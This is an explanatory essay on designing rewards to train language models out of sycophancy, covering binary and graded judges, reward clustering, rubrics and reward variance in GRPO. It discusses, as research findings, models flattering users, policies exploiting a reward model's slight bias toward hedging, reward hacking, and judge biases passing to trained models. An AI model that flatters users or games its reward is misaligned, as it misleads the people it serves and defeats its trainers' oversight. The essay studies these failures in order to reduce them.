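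*Are You Sure You're Sure?* criticises existing benchmarks because each fixes the number of turns, the content of the objection and whether the user names an alternative answer. A model trained on one such script might learn to resist that script and little else. Varying the pressure would help, and it would also allow yes/no checks to capture some differences in degree. SYCON-Bench, which the paper discusses, counts how many rounds of objections a model withstands before it concedes. A model that gives in at once scores worse than one that gives in after four rounds, although each round needs only a yes or no.

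### Sycophancy that needs a judge

Suppose a user shares a clumsy poem and asks what the model thinks. The model might call it promising, moving or ready to publish. There is no answer key for how much praise the poem deserves, and no obvious line between fair encouragement and flattery. Even if everyone agreed on a line, calling the poem ready to publish would do more harm than praising it slightly too much, so it would still matter how far a reply crossed the line. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* describes ELEPHANT, a benchmark for this kind of social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of a user's self-image.

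The antibiotics example falls between the poem and the multiple-choice question. The fact is easy to check, but the model replies in free text, and a program can't reliably tell a correction from an evasion. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) partly addresses this problem for open answers in general by giving the grader an expert-written reference answer along with the response. The grader then doesn't have to work out whether antibiotics cure colds, but it still has to detect when a reply states the fact and then plans a course of pills anyway.

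### Recovering degrees from yes/no votes

A judge that answers only yes or no can still produce a graded score if its answers to the same reply vary. Suppose a language model reads three replies about the poem and answers "sycophantic" with probability 0.2 for the first, 0.5 for the second and 0.8 for the third. A single vote on each reply gives only 0 or 1. If the judge votes five times on each, the expected shares of yes votes are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the reward is one minus the expected share, the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

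Five votes give only a rough estimate. If q is the probability of a yes, the average of n votes has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

which for five votes is 0.18 at q = 0.2 or 0.8 and 0.22 at q = 0.5. That is enough to rank the first reply above the third 97% of the time, compared with 64% for a single vote each. It ranks the first above the second only 76% of the time, with a tie in 16% of cases and the wrong order in 8%. A group of eight replies would also need 40 judgements instead of eight. The votes have to be separate random draws, since a judge set to give its most likely answer would repeat itself five times. Where the software exposes the judge's probability of answering yes, a designer can use that number directly and skip the voting.

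Even single votes carry this information over many training steps. A reply that gets a yes 20% of the time earns 0.8 on average, and one that gets a yes 80% of the time earns 0.2, so the model can learn to prefer the first, though more noisily than with five votes. However, averaging five votes produces six possible scores, so the reward is no longer binary. This method therefore supports the use of yes/no judgements more than the use of yes/no rewards.

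The average also measures how likely the judge is to object, which may not match how bad the reply is. The two agree if the judge works like a noisy threshold. Suppose a reply has severity s, and the judge estimates s with some random error and answers yes when the estimate exceeds a threshold t. If the error is logistic, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a yes is 1/(1 + e^(−(s − t))). Probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 then correspond to severities 1.4 below the threshold, at the threshold and 1.4 above it, so the votes recover both the order and the spacing of the severities.

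Repeated yes/no checks recover much less of the difference between replies that are far from the threshold. A reply 5 units above the threshold gets a yes 99.3% of the time, and one 8 units above gets a yes 99.97% of the time. Both will almost always get five yeses out of five, so extravagant praise could earn the same reward as dangerous flattery.

Averaged votes can also rank replies in the wrong order. A judge might object 95% of the time to a reply that opens with "What a wonderful question!" because the flattery is obvious, although it does little damage. A reply that builds a treatment plan on a false belief might divide the votes evenly because the problem is hard to spot. Training on the averages would then penalise the compliment more than the plan. Votes may also divide because the question is ambiguous. *Discretizing Reward Models* uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for preferences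 that come from personal context or interpretation instead of a real difference in quality, and more votes can't remove it.

A designer could get closer to measuring severity by asking three yes/no questions about the reply itself: whether it endorses the false claim, whether it helps the user act on the claim, and whether the user could come to harm by following it. Counting the yeses gives four levels, although the designer then has to decide whether each question should count equally.

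## The case for a few levels: small score differences are often noise

Counting yes/no answers produces a reward with a few levels. Some researchers think a reward should seldom have more, because a grader's finer distinctions are often noise. For example, a reward model might score two equally good replies correcting the user about antibiotics at 7.3 and 7.6 because of a difference in wording. GRPO would then train the model towards the wording that scored 7.6.

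Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta make this case in *Discretizing Reward Models*. They call a reward model oversensitive when it gives different scores to equally good responses.

### Good against bad, and equal against equal

The Wimbledon question mentioned earlier shows the problem. Viswanathan and colleagues took eight possible answers, six of them correct, and scored them with popular reward models. The table gives the scores from one of these models, ArmoRM, and the advantages GRPO would compute if the eight answers formed a group.

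| Answer | Title won in 2019 | ArmoRM score | Advantage from ArmoRM | Advantage from a correct 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | 0.084 | +1.90 | +0.58 |
| Simona Halep | Women's singles | 0.074 | +1.39 | +0.58 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | 0.048 | +0.05 | +0.58 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | 0.042 | −0.26 | +0.58 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | 0.032 | −0.78 | +0.58 |
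| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | 0.031 | −0.83 | +0.58 |
| Jack Sock | None | 0.035 | −0.63 | −1.73 |
| Martina Hingis | None | 0.031 | −0.83 | −1.73 |

Training on ArmoRM's scores would make three of the six correct answers less likely. It would also penalize Cabal, who won a title, more than Sock, who didn't.

The researchers measure two abilities separately. Let u be a response's true quality, r its score, and ε a tolerance below which a gap in scores counts as a tie. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

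$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = 1 - P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| > \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two responses gets a clearly higher score. Specificity is the chance that two equally good responses get about the same score, and oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

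The table contains 12 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. ArmoRM scores the right answer higher by more than the tolerance of 0.008 in seven of them, so its discriminative ability is 58%. In another 16 pairs, both answers are right (15 pairs) or both are wrong (one pair). Only three of these pairs have scores within the tolerance, so its specificity is 19%. Another reward model, Skywork V1, reached 83% discriminative ability and 25% specificity with a tolerance of 3 points on its own scale. It scored Djokovic 18 points above Farah, but Farah and Sock only half a point apart.

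Benchmarks rarely catch this because they mostly test whether a reward model scores a good response above a worse one. The top models do so 94% of the time on RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 includes questions with tied answers, but these make up only a sixteenth of the average score.

### How a perfect ranking can still mislead

A reward model can even put every good response above every bad one and still be oversensitive. To prove this, Viswanathan and colleagues assume that true quality comes in whole-number classes, and that the score is

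$$r = s \cdot u + d + \eta$$

where s is the distance between neighbouring classes, d is a constant and η is an error smaller than s/2 in either direction. Suppose s is 1 and d is 0. Bad responses (u = 0) then score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good ones (u = 1) between 0.5 and 1.5. The ranges don't overlap, so the ranking is perfect. But two equally good responses might score 0.6 and 1.4, a wider gap than between a bad response at 0.4 and a good one at 0.6.

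If the errors are spread evenly over their range and the tolerance ε is measured as a fraction of s, discriminative ability for neighbouring classes is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). A tolerance of 0.1 gives a discriminative ability of 99.5% and a specificity of 19%. A larger tolerance raises specificity but treats more real differences as ties. The average of the two measures is highest at a tolerance of 2/3, where it reaches 5/6, or about 83%. With only two classes, a single threshold halfway between them makes both measures 100%.

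The error is a property of the response, unlike the random variation in a judge's repeated votes, so the same phrase can earn the same small bonus every time and the policy can learn to use it. Razin and colleagues had found that a policy learns faster when the reward model's scores vary more. Viswanathan and colleagues qualify this finding, arguing that variation helps when it separates responses of different quality but does harm when the responses are equally good.

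The assumption that quality falls into whole-number classes matters most for sycophancy. The researchers defend it by arguing that people can perceive only a limited number of differences in quality. If quality were continuous, two responses would almost never tie, and there would be nothing for specificity to measure. The Meta study's seven response types look like such classes, but replies within one type can still differ. A gentle correction in the first sentence probably serves the user better than one at the end of five paragraphs, so a designer who puts both in one class is partly deciding that the difference doesn't matter.

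The limit on the error is also optimistic. Both reward models exceed it in the Wimbledon example, where Sock outscores Farah. An appendix to the paper therefore repeats the analysis with bell-curve errors, which have no upper limit. The single threshold now has a drawback. If the distance between two classes is twice the standard deviation of the error, then at zero tolerance the threshold raises specificity from 0% to 73% but lowers discriminative ability from 92% to 71%.

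The researchers prove that the average of the two measures still improves at every tolerance from zero up to the full distance between the classes. But that average weights both measures equally, and a designer who mainly wants to catch dangerous flattery might prefer the raw score.

### Reward clustering

In practice, nobody knows where the true classes begin and end. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them with an algorithm called reward clustering, which works on any neural reward model without retraining it:

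1. The reward model scores each response in the group.
2. It scores each response four more times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units on each pass. The spread of these scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty about that response.
3. For every pair of responses, the algorithm calculates the probability that their true scores lie within a distance Δ of each other, treating each score as the centre of a bell curve with that spread.
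4. It groups responses into clusters so that every pair in a cluster has a probability above a cutoff, p*.
5. It ranks the clusters by average score and uses the ranks as rewards, in whole-number steps.

For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10 points and p* to 0.8. Suppose that, for seven of the Wimbledon answers, each answer's dropout scores have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Answer | Skywork V1 score | Cluster |
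|---|---|---|
| Djokovic | −1.3 | Upper |
| Strýcová | −1.7 | Upper |
| Hsieh | −8.2 | Upper |
| Cabal | −15.4 | Lower |
| Sock (wrong) | −18.8 | Lower |
| Farah | −19.3 | Lower |
| Hingis (wrong) | −21.9 | Lower |

Hsieh and Djokovic are 6.9 points apart, which gives them an 86% chance of being within 10 points of each other, so they can share a cluster. Hsieh and Cabal would also pass, at 84%. But Cabal and Djokovic have only a 7% chance, and every pair in a cluster must pass, so Cabal falls into the lower cluster. The model no longer learns to prefer Djokovic to Hsieh. It still learns to avoid two correct answers, because their scores place them among the wrong ones and clustering can't correct that.

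A large Δ can also erase real differences. Δ was set to 0.08 for ArmoRM, whose eight scores span only 0.053. If the dropout passes agree closely, all eight answers form one cluster and the model learns nothing from the prompt. That may be better than learning a false preference, but the model also doesn't learn that Sock is wrong. The researchers chose Δ and p* using just 13 handwritten prompts, so a developer training against sycophancy would need to choose them again using examples of sycophantic replies.

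The ranks also discard the distances between clusters. The steps between clusters are therefore equal, as in the reward 1 − level/6, no matter how far apart the reward model's scores were.

### Results on tied answers

The researchers tested the method on the tied-answer questions in RewardBench 2, treating all correct answers to a question as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad. They counted two scores as tied if they differed by at most a tenth of the spread for that prompt. Each cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity.

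| Reward model | Raw score | Clustered | Split at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% / 42.4% | 97.4% / 52.5% | 67.6% / 60.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% / 45.2% | 96.0% / 50.4% | 67.3% / 60.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% / 41.4% | 82.6% / 78.5% | 66.5% / 59.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% / 35.4% | 85.4% / 56.0% | 65.7% / 58.7% |

Clustering improved the average of the two measures for all four models. The gain was largest for GRM, where specificity nearly doubled, and small for Skywork V2. The Skywork V1 result may be less reliable than it looks, because a table in the paper's appendix gives clustering with the default four passes a specificity of 43.6%, barely above the raw score's.

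Viswanathan and colleagues describe the loss of discriminative ability as modest, but it looks larger under the benchmark's own, stricter accuracy measure, which counts a question as correct only if every right answer outscores every wrong one. Clustering lowered this accuracy from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM, since a question fails if even one right answer is in the same cluster as a wrong one.

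The binary reward in the last column had the lowest average for every model. It passes the top half of the responses, however many are good. In the ArmoRM example, it would pass four champions and fail the other two along with Sock and Hingis. These low averages are evidence against using the median as a pass mark, but not against binary rewards in general, since the ideal reward in the proof was binary, with a threshold in the right place. Still, the case against tiny score differences doesn't favour binary rewards, because a badly placed threshold can do more damage than the noise it removes.

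The researchers also averaged four dropout scores without forming clusters. This lowered the average of the two measures slightly for three models and clearly for GRM, which fits their claim that the errors are consistent preferences that averaging does not remove.

### Training on clustered rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether oversensitivity harms a policy by training reward models to have a slight preference for hedging. They made two kinds of comparison from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responses. In the first, both responses had the same style, and the preferred one followed the user's instructions, which a program could check. In the second, both were equally correct, and the preferred one hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained one reward model on a 90-10 mixture of the two kinds and another on an 80-20 mixture, then trained policies against each.

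With the 80-20 mixture and raw scores, the policy first got better at following instructions and then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. One prompt was a riddle about something easy to get into and hard to get out of. After 32 steps, the policy answered that it was possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a casino. After 112 steps, its answer was a string of clauses containing "possibly". With clustered rewards, the policy had settled on a casino by step 64 and gave the same answer, word for word, at step 112.

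At 90-10, training on raw scores still reduced correctness, though the excess was less obvious. Clipping, which limits the most extreme scores, worked well at 90-10 but failed badly at 80-20.

Hedging in this experiment resembles flattery that raters like slightly, because both preferences are weak in the data but easy for a policy to satisfy in every reply. Clustering removes a preference only when the score difference it causes is small compared with Δ. If raters strongly prefer flattery, flattering replies will land in a higher cluster and training will reward them as before. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found that problems with sycophancy, length and overconfidence persisted. Whether clustering would help with those models depends on how large a bonus they give sycophancy.

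In the last experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues used the four existing reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts. Half the prompts came from mathematics and instruction-following datasets and half from real conversations with chatbots. They ran each setting three times and tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Four reward models, three tests and two strengths of the drift penalty gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustering significantly improved results in ten of these and did not significantly worsen them in any.

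"Significant" here means a difference of more than one standard deviation across three runs, which is a low bar for gains but can also hide losses. If a method normally scores 50 but one of its three runs collapses to 0, the average falls by 17 points while the standard deviation rises to 29, so the decline doesn't count as significant. The researchers report similar collapses in two clustered settings on MATH, one involving a single run, in which the policy answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the actual question. The same failure affected training on raw scores.

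The ten-to-zero split is still hard to attribute to chance, because significant gains and losses should be about equally common if clustering made no difference. But the 24 comparisons aren't independent, since each trained policy was evaluated on all three tests.

All the training runs used the same base model and algorithm, and all three tests have answers that a program can mark right or wrong. Such tests suit the assumption that quality comes in a few classes. The researchers warn that merging scores could slow learning and lower the best performance a model reaches. This warning matters more for sycophancy, which may have more degrees worth keeping. Clustering also made training take about 15% longer.

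### Traits carried by small differences

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a policy can learn from score differences that look meaningless. In its experiments, small language models wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the same base model, given a preference for one animal by either an instruction such as "You love elephants" or fine-tuning. The reward was the list's log-likelihood, a continuous measure of how probable the list is under the judge model.

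The researchers paired each run with another that started from the same weights but used a judge with a different favourite animal. Comparing the two runs cancels out whatever the students learned from both judges, such as the format of the list. After 80 training steps, they tested which animal each student favoured.

The experiment covered 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two because the lists failed a validity check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved towards its judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount, even with lists of numbers. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7% between the twin runs. In several combinations, the animal the student actually named hardly changed.

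The preference slightly affected the scores. Judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and in the number lists they tended to favour larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. This part of the signal made up between 0.4% and 4% of the judges' total effect on the student. GRPO preserved it by standardising scores within each group, which keeps the pattern of which responses scored slightly higher. When the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, the transfer disappeared.

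They then repeated the experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these dispositions carried over to the students' own answers. A judge's sycophancy might carry over in the same way, even when the judge is grading tasks unrelated to sycophancy. Using a judge from another model family could reduce the risk, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer from such judges, although they could have missed a small effect.

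A log-likelihood is far finer than a mark from 1 to 5, so an ordinary rubric grader probably transmits less of its bias. Coarser rewards should reduce this transmission further, but they may not eliminate it, because a slight bias can still decide which side of a boundary a borderline reply falls on.

### Levels learned from people's labels

Reward clustering adjusts a reward model after it has been trained. Another approach is to ask raters how much better or worse one response is than another, and train the reward model on their answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two datasets in which people compared responses on a seven-level scale from significantly worse to significantly better, with a tie in the middle.

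Earlier methods set the meaning of these levels by hand. For Llama 2, for example, Meta experimented with score margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four strengths of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues instead let training find thresholds on the gap between two responses' scores. If g is the gap, ζ is the first threshold and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the probability of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\zeta - g) - \sigma(-\zeta - g)$$

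Suppose the thresholds are ±1, ±2 and ±4. Two responses with equal scores then have a 46% chance of a tie. If one scores 3 points higher, the chance of a tie drops to 10%. The rater calls the higher-scoring response slightly better 15% of the time, better 46% and significantly better 27%, and prefers the other response the remaining 2%. The ordinary yes/no comparison is the same model with a single threshold at zero. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) likewise treats binary feedback as ordinal feedback with two levels.

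The researchers trained reward models from three language models on both datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, for twelve comparisons in all. Their best version had the highest average in seven. The gain was clearer in predicting how strongly people preferred a response. On 448 test pairs, the model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best conventional reward model with thresholds fitted after training reached 16.1% and 48.7%.

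Even the better model therefore missed the exact level in seven cases out of ten. That supports using only a few levels, since a grader that usually lands within one step on a seven-level scale isn't precise enough for scores with several decimal places. The method was also robust to consistent misuse of the scale. Shifting every label by one level barely changed the benchmark results, because the thresholds moved to compensate.

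The trained reward model still gives each response a continuous score, and its thresholds apply to the gap between two responses' scores. GRPO would use every small difference in those scores unless the designer applied the thresholds during policy training, perhaps by treating any gap inside the tie band as zero. A threshold learned from thousands of human judgements could then replace the hand-picked Δ in reward clustering. Afsharrad and colleagues evaluated only reward models and didn't test whether their levels produce better policies.

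### Levels built from yes/no criteria

A designer can also build levels out of separate yes/no checks, like the three questions at the end of the previous section. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medicine and science, with a different rubric for every prompt. A language model wrote the criteria after reading a reference answer and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, a judge checks each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

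$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. The researchers used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A rubric for the antibiotics user might look like this:

| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics don't cure colds | Essential | 1.0 |
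| Advises against taking the leftover pills | Important | 0.7 |
| Suggests something that eases a cold | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids helping the user plan a course of pills | Pitfall | 0.9 |

A reply that meets all but the optional criterion scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. A reply that states the fact and then plans a course of pills anyway scores 0.34, and one that only asks how long the user has been ill scores 0.31. The self-contradicting reply scores slightly higher than the evasive one, and many designers would want the opposite order.

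Rubrics can also produce many levels. Four criteria give five possible scores if they are weighted equally, but up to 16 if they aren't, and the rubrics in the study averaged 7.5 criteria. Rubrics still have an advantage over a reward model's decimal scores, because a designer can trace every difference in score to a named criterion and remove that criterion if it doesn't matter.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In their best method, a judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. This beat using a judge that gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. A weighted sum of yes/no answers also beat the untrained model, but they found that fixed weights could be brittle. Since both the best method and the judge without a rubric used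 ten levels, the gain came from telling the judge what to look for, not from the number of levels.

Their other tests partly address whether every criterion should count equally. The trained model scored 37.2% on a subset of HealthBench with the importance labels and 38.8% without them, so the labels didn't help. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, perhaps because it is hard for a language model to predict how another model will fail. This difficulty may affect a sycophancy rubric more, since much of what it has to catch is a pitfall.

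Rubrics can also work alongside exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study that used checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The mixture did better than either kind of reward alone.

### One number for different complaints

However many levels a reward has, a single number can't show why a response lost marks. If accuracy and warmth each make up half the reward, a blunt correction and a friendly falsehood both score 0.5, and GRPO treats them as equals.

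Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, argues that merging different complaints into one score may contribute to sycophancy. A rater may mark a response down because it is false or because it raises an unwelcome doubt. If both complaints lower the same score, a model can raise its reward by sounding smooth and confident without becoming more accurate. Parris calls this merging "semantic reward collapse" and proposes keeping separate scores for truthfulness, usefulness, format and openness about uncertainty. The last would be protected so that a model couldn't make up for hiding its doubts by being more useful.

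Parris offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiments. He predicts, among other things, that models trained on separate scores would admit uncertainty more often without becoming much less helpful. The proposal is also hard to fit into GRPO, which needs one advantage for each response. A designer could compute an advantage for each of the four scores, but would still have to decide how to weigh honesty about uncertainty against pleasantness before updating the model.

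## How much learning signal each kind of reward gives

A model can learn from a reward only if its own replies earn different rewards. A continuous reward can distinguish more replies than a binary one, but the model won't necessarily learn faster from it, because the scores it gives them may be nearly equal. When a binary reward distinguishes two replies, their scores differ by the full range of the scale.

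The measure of spread that matters here is reward variance. Razin and colleagues define it for one policy and one prompt as the average squared distance between a response's reward and the average reward:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)^2\big]$$

E is the average over the replies the model would write, weighted by how often each occurs, and r̄ is the average reward. Suppose a model endorses a false claim in half its replies and stays neutral in the other half. The reward 1 − level/6 gives these replies 0 and 0.5. Each is 0.25 from the average, so the variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. A reply the model never writes adds nothing to the variance, even if it would earn a high reward.

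Training requires some variance in reward. This differs from the variance that writers on reinforcement learning often treat as a nuisance, which is usually the random error in an estimated update.

### Why a small spread slows learning

The gradient of the average reward is the list of its slopes with respect to the model's weights. It gives the direction in which the average rises fastest, and its length gives the rate. For one prompt,

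$$\nabla \bar r = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)\,\nabla \log p(y)\big]$$

where p(y) is the probability of response y, and ∇ log p(y) is the direction that makes y likelier. Each response pulls the weights towards itself if its reward is above average and pushes them away if its reward is below. The force depends on the distance from the average. If all the likely responses have rewards close to the average, all the pulls are weak. An excellent but very unlikely response barely helps, because it counts only as often as the model writes it.

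Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turned this into a limit. For rewards between −1 and 1, they proved that

$$\|\nabla \bar r\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here L is the response length in tokens (words or pieces of words), γ is the maximum sensitivity of the model's next-token scores to a change in its weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward (the square root of its variance). If σ falls to an eighth of its value, the upper limit on the gradient falls to a quarter of its value.

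The formula for the gradient gives a stricter ceiling. A language model turns its raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which keeps the length of ∇ log p(y) below √2·L·γ for every response. The average distance between a reward and r̄ is at most σ. The gradient therefore can't exceed √2·L·γ·σ, so dividing the spread σ by eight also divides the ceiling by eight. Under either ceiling, a small spread guarantees a weak gradient, but the gradient can also be weak when the spread is large.

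Neither limit depends on the average reward, so a model whose replies are all equally bad gets as little direction as one whose replies are all excellent. Razin and colleagues expect a signal this weak in two common situations: when the new task's text differs from what the model first learned on, and when developers try to reverse a habit the model already has. Training against sycophancy often means reversing such a habit. If a model nearly always goes along with a certain kind of user, its replies to those users will all be about equally bad.

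Adam, the usual optimiser for applying the updates, doesn't solve the problem by itself. It rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, so a prompt whose replies hardly differ still contributes almost nothing compared with the others in its batch. The 2023 paper proves a similar limit for PPO, a widely used algorithm that, like GRPO, caps each update.

Razin and colleagues measured how common such prompts are in GRUE, a collection of seven text-generation datasets, using two early language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. They estimated the mean and spread of the reward for each prompt from ten sampled responses. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with almost no spread and a low average reward. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on those prompts. On datasets where such prompts were more common, it did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model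 to imitate example answers.

Those datasets reward responses with measures such as word overlap with a reference text, which can take many values, so a continuous scale didn't prevent the problem. If all the summaries a model writes overlap with the reference about equally badly, their rewards differ only slightly, however fine the scale.

Learning was still extremely slow in controlled experiments that ruled out a failure to find better responses as the cause. A higher learning rate, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output were all inadequate remedies. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning worked best. On some datasets, fine-tuning on answers to just 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

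In the antibiotics example, a developer could show the model some example corrections before reinforcement learning starts, so that even a strict binary reward would have successes to reinforce. This weakens the argument that a model that rarely passes needs a continuous reward, although someone has to write the examples.

### How an accurate reward can teach slowly

A weak gradient at the start would matter less if it quickly grew. In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues showed that it can't grow quickly, because the rates at which the gradient itself changes are also small when the variance is low. They derived a minimum for the time t needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount:

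$$t \ge C \cdot V^{-1/3}$$

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the responses, the drift penalty and how strongly the network responds to changes in its weights. The minimum time doubles if V falls to an eighth of its value and rises tenfold if V falls to a thousandth. The result holds for any measure of improvement, including true quality and the training reward.

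Reward-model benchmarks report accuracy, the share of response pairs ranked correctly, which doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a model replies to a false claim at each of the seven agreement levels equally often, and that less agreement is always better. The table compares three rewards on the 21 pairs of levels.

| Reward | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 at level 6, rising by 0.001 per level to 0.506 | 21 | 0.000004 |
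| 1 − level/6 | 21 | 0.111 |
| 1 for levels 0 and 1, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.204 |

A tie counts as an error in the accuracy calculation when the two responses differ in true quality. The binary reward produces eleven such ties, so its accuracy is only 48%, but it has the largest variance of the three rewards.

Razin and colleagues proved that, for any starting policy, there are perfectly accurate reward models that improve true quality arbitrarily slowly compared with one that is almost completely inaccurate. The proof doesn't show how often real reward models behave this way. It also uses a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable number, whereas a real model's responses share weights.

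A designer could fix the first reward in the table by multiplying it by a thousand. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c², so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't help when a reward model uses most of its range on responses the policy never produces, because the policy's own responses still cover the same small share of that range.

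The best reward therefore depends on the model being trained, as the paper also proves. The next table compares two hypothetical models responding to the same false claim. The flattering model writes 50% of its replies at level 6, 30% at level 5 and 20% at level 4. The careful model writes 20% at level 3, 40% at level 1 and 40% at level 0. Each cell gives the reward variance, followed by the share of groups of eight replies that contain at least two different rewards.

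| Reward | Flattering model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for levels 0 and 1, otherwise 0 | 0 / 0% | 0.160 / 83% |
| 1 for levels 0 to 4, otherwise 0 | 0.160 / 83% | 0 / 0% |
| 1 − level/6 | 0.017 / 99.6% | 0.033 / 99.9% |

Each binary reward gives a learning signal for only one of the two models. The graded reward gives a signal for both, but its variance is much smaller than that of the binary reward that suits each model. A developer who picks a binary reward because it worked on another company's model could easily get no learning signal on their own.

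Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on standard datasets of human preferences, supported the theory. Razin and colleagues also found cases in which a reward model gave better results than the true reward it was meant to imitate, because its scores varied more. This result concerns training efficiency, and accuracy still matters. They warn that a less accurate reward model is more open to reward hacking, since a change that raises its score may not improve true quality. A sycophancy grader with widely spread scores and a slight bias toward flattery would be a poor choice for a long training run, even if early progress were fast.

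### Why binary rewards vary the most

The tables above show binary rewards with more variance than the graded one. This is a general fact about rewards between 0 and 1. Let m be the average reward. Since r lies between 0 and 1, r² is never larger than r, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] \le \mathbb{E}[r] = m$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - m^2 \le m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

Among rewards between 0 and 1 with the same average, a binary reward has the largest variance, because r² equals r when r is 0 or 1 and is smaller than r for any value in between. With an average of 0.5, a binary reward has a variance of 0.25. If half the responses score 0.4 and half score 0.6, the average is the same but the variance is 0.01.

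Replacing a graded reward with a pass mark normally changes the average, often drastically, so the condition that the averages are equal usually does not hold. In the earlier example, the eight replies to the antibiotics user had an average graded reward of 0.27, but under the strict pass mark their average was 0, so m(1 − m) was also 0.

Comparing particular thresholds avoids this problem. The reward 1 − level/6 is the average of the six possible pass/fail rewards, so its standard deviation can't be larger than the average of theirs. At least one threshold therefore always gives as much variance as the graded reward, and usually more. For the flattering model, the best threshold separates level 6 from all lower levels. Half the replies pass, so the variance is 0.25, about fifteen times that of the graded reward.

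The difference is greatest when a model's replies split evenly between two neighbouring levels. A binary reward with its threshold between those levels has a variance of 0.25, while the graded reward has a variance of 0.007, one thirty-sixth as much. But the other five thresholds give zero variance. A designer who doesn't know where the replies will fall may reasonably accept the graded reward's smaller variance to avoid the risk of having none, especially since the replies will shift to other levels during training.

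This changes the reason for using continuous scores more than it weakens it. They help when a threshold would put nearly all the model's replies on one side, not simply because their variance is larger. That situation is common for a badly sycophantic model and rare for one that already corrects users half the time.

### What GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes

The results so far apply to an update that weights each response by its reward minus the average reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Unlike Adam, GRPO rescales each prompt separately, so it can enlarge the signal from a prompt whose rewards differ only slightly.

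Suppose one model passes a binary check in 1% of its replies, and another writes replies that score 0.4 and 0.6 equally often. Both have a reward variance of about 0.01, so they look alike under the variance theorem. But when GRPO samples eight replies, the first model's group contains a success only about 8% of the time, while the second model's group contains both scores 99% of the time. If those scores are evenly split, the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes up for differences between rewards that are small, but not for differences that rarely occur, because it has no effect on a group whose rewards are all identical.

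Dividing by the group's standard deviation favors continuous rewards in a way that the m(1 − m) bound on variance doesn't reflect. Suppose a group's replies split evenly between levels 5 and 6. The graded reward gives them 0.17 and 0, and a well-placed binary reward gives them 1 and 0. After the division, the advantages are ±1 in both cases. The binary reward's larger variance therefore no longer strengthens the learning signal, but there is still a risk that it gives every reply the same score.

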